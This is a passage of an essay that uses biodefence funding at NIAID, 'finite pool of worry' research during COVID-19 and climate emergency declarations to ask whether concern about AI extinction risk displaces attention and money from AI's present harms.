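*The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) describes how NIAID came to use money from AIDS and other research to pay for a biodefence vaccine. The White House budget office and two departments wanted NIAID to fund the vaccine's advanced development and obtain 25 million doses. Fauci had agreed with the budget office on an extra $250 million, but Congress withdrew the money because it did not want NIH buying medicines. NIAID still had to produce the vaccine. Fauci called this an "unfunded mandate" and spread the cost, by then $233 million, over two years. Half of the first year's share came from biodefence and half from AIDS and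 other research. All of the second year's share was to come from biodefence.

If the two years' shares were equal, research outside biodefence lost about $58 million:

233 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 58.

That was around 2.4% of NIAID's non-biodefence budget for 2003. To find the money, NIAID cut six months from projects it funded that year, so a five-year grant was shortened to four and a half years. AIDS researchers were furious, and two members of Congress took up their case. A team working on drugs against anthrax also lost half a year, even though its work was classed as biodefence.

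This is much better evidence of crowding out than the grant counts, because the people who moved the money explained at the time where it came from and why. It is also compatible with a literal reading of NIAID's later claim that the new funds took nothing from other research, since the money taken from other research went to an urgent task that had arrived without its funds.

A similar problem may have occurred in the states. OODA Loop's *Bioterrorism Preparedness Is Criticized* summarises a report by the nonprofit Trust for America's Health, which found that most states had cut their own public health spending while receiving federal bioterrorism money. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not check whether states were using its money to replace their own. But CBS News linked the cuts to state budget crises, and a state short of money might have cut public health spending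 even without a federal grant.

### Benefits for ordinary diseases

Biodefence money also supported research on common infections. NIAID's biodefence lists included *Salmonella*, influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis as well as smallpox. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding for outside research on *Salmonella* rose by 270%, and on tuberculosis by 105%. NIAID attributed much of the increase for *Salmonella* and other food- and water-borne germs to biodefence funds. Funding for malaria research grew by only 40%, slightly less than the 46% growth in NIAID's non-biodefence budget. Public health therefore gained, but some of the largest increases went to diseases whose microbes NIAID also regarded as possible weapons.

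Biodefence products were slow to arrive. Fauci promised in 2002 that within ten years NIAID would produce a vaccine and two kinds of drug for each of about two dozen bioweapon diseases. Six years later, Scientific American found that manufacturers were not yet making any of them commercially. A safer smallpox vaccine was then close to delivery, and it later proved useful against mpox, a natural disease. NIAID's *Mpox Vaccines* describes the institute's support for its development, from animal studies to mid-stage human trials, and regulators have since approved it for mpox as well as smallpox. Doctors used it in the US mpox outbreak of 2022, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

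Mpox is a close relative of smallpox, so this is an especially favourable case. It shows that work on a feared catastrophe can help people with an existing disease, but it does not show that this work helped them more than spending $1.5 billion a year directly on common diseases would have.

### Limited worry and the pandemic

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when other worries become more pressing. Weber (2006) later warned that campaigners should be careful when raising concern about global warming, because it could reduce concern about other relevant risks. Her warning resembles the distraction claim about AI. Early evidence seemed to support her, since concern about climate change declined during the recession that began in 2008.

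COVID-19 was a severe test of displacement because it suddenly dominated the news and people's lives. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for respondents and their families, fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Respondents also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% thought the reverse.

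Attention to climate did fall. Evensen and colleagues examined almost 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months.

The survey has some weaknesses. It asked about beliefs and seriousness, which are not quite the same as worry, and a third of the people in the first round did not take part in the second. Youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires also happened between the two rounds, and could have raised concern enough to hide an effect of the pandemic.

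*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry directly, and separately from attention, in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two tended to rise together, and the belief that they were related did not fully explain why. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention to threats, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

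Other researchers have read similar data differently. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and treated this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But tweet counts measure attention more directly than they measure worry. The same study noted that traditional media covered climate change more in 2021, so attention did not fall in all media at the same time. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, describes the evidence for limited worry as mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

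These results fit the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. They also show that a survey of concern can miss a fall in attention. People may remain just as worried about biased hiring software while reading and talking about it half as often, and a politician who judges public interest from the news would see only the decline.

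The pandemic is an imperfect comparison because COVID-19 was the immediate danger and climate change the slower one, whereas the distraction claim is that concern about slower dangers draws attention from immediate ones. If anything, the pandemic evidence suggests that a sudden AI-related disaster could draw attention from preparation for worse disasters.

### Declaring a climate emergency

When a council declares a climate emergency, it applies a dramatic label to a danger its members already know about. In the survey by Evensen and colleagues, people who supported such declarations by the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments were more likely to see climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19, even after allowing for how serious they thought climate change was. This finding concerns voters' opinions, so it doesn't show whether a declaration changes a budget.

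Comparing councils where the vote was close would help a researcher measure any effect of climate emergency declarations on budgets. Councils already inclined to spend on the climate are more likely to declare an emergency, and this comparison reduces the resulting bias. Suppose one council passes a declaration by 26 votes to 24 and a similar council rejects one by the same margin. If, across many such pairs, the councils that passed declarations later spend more on insulating public buildings, the declarations are a plausible cause.

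The researcher would also have to rule out relabelling, such as moving the cost of new school boilers from "maintenance" to "climate", and find out whether any extra money came from a national grant, higher local taxes or the library budget.

### What carries over to AI

The history of biodefence funding suggests that displacement is easier to see once budgets stop growing. NIAID's non-biodefence grants kept increasing until 2003, and the microbiologists published their protest after growth had slowed. Philanthropic funding now seems to be rising for work on both AI's present harms and its extreme risks, but this is little guide to what funders will do when the total levels off.

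Which research benefits also depends on how broadly funders define a category. *Salmonella* research benefited because NIAID's lists extended beyond the worst weapons. Work on AI attacks against hospitals could similarly benefit from catastrophic-risk funding, but work on discrimination in lending seems more likely to be left out, as the model microbes were from NIAID's lists.

The cause of the increase in biodefence funding is harder to apply to AI. Funding rose after anthrax had killed people, whereas the 2023 extinction statement warned of something that had not happened. Biodefence is therefore a better guide to how governments respond to actual AI incidents, such as those that preceded Britain's extra funding for its AI Security Institute, than to the effect of merely describing AI as an extinction risk.

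Officials also had a clearer idea of what to buy. They could order a vaccine for a named disease, and König and colleagues' research on perceived control suggests that spending would be faster in such a case. Even so, NIH announced a 20-fold increase in its highest-security laboratory space without having assessed how much it needed. Funders trying to prevent a loss of control over AI have no equivalent of a vaccine, so they will find it even harder to judge how much money the work can use.

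The two sides could not agree on what had happened at NIAID even though its accounts were public. AI funding is harder to trace because it comes from many donors, companies and governments, some of which publish incomplete records or none. Having separate funders may also limit one kind of displacement. NIAID could shorten AIDS grants to pay for an anthrax vaccine because it controlled both budgets, but a foundation worried about extinction cannot take money from the Ford Foundation's grants on workers' rights. A similar transfer is more likely inside a government department or an AI company that pays for both kinds of work, especially if its leaders assign an urgent new task without funding it.
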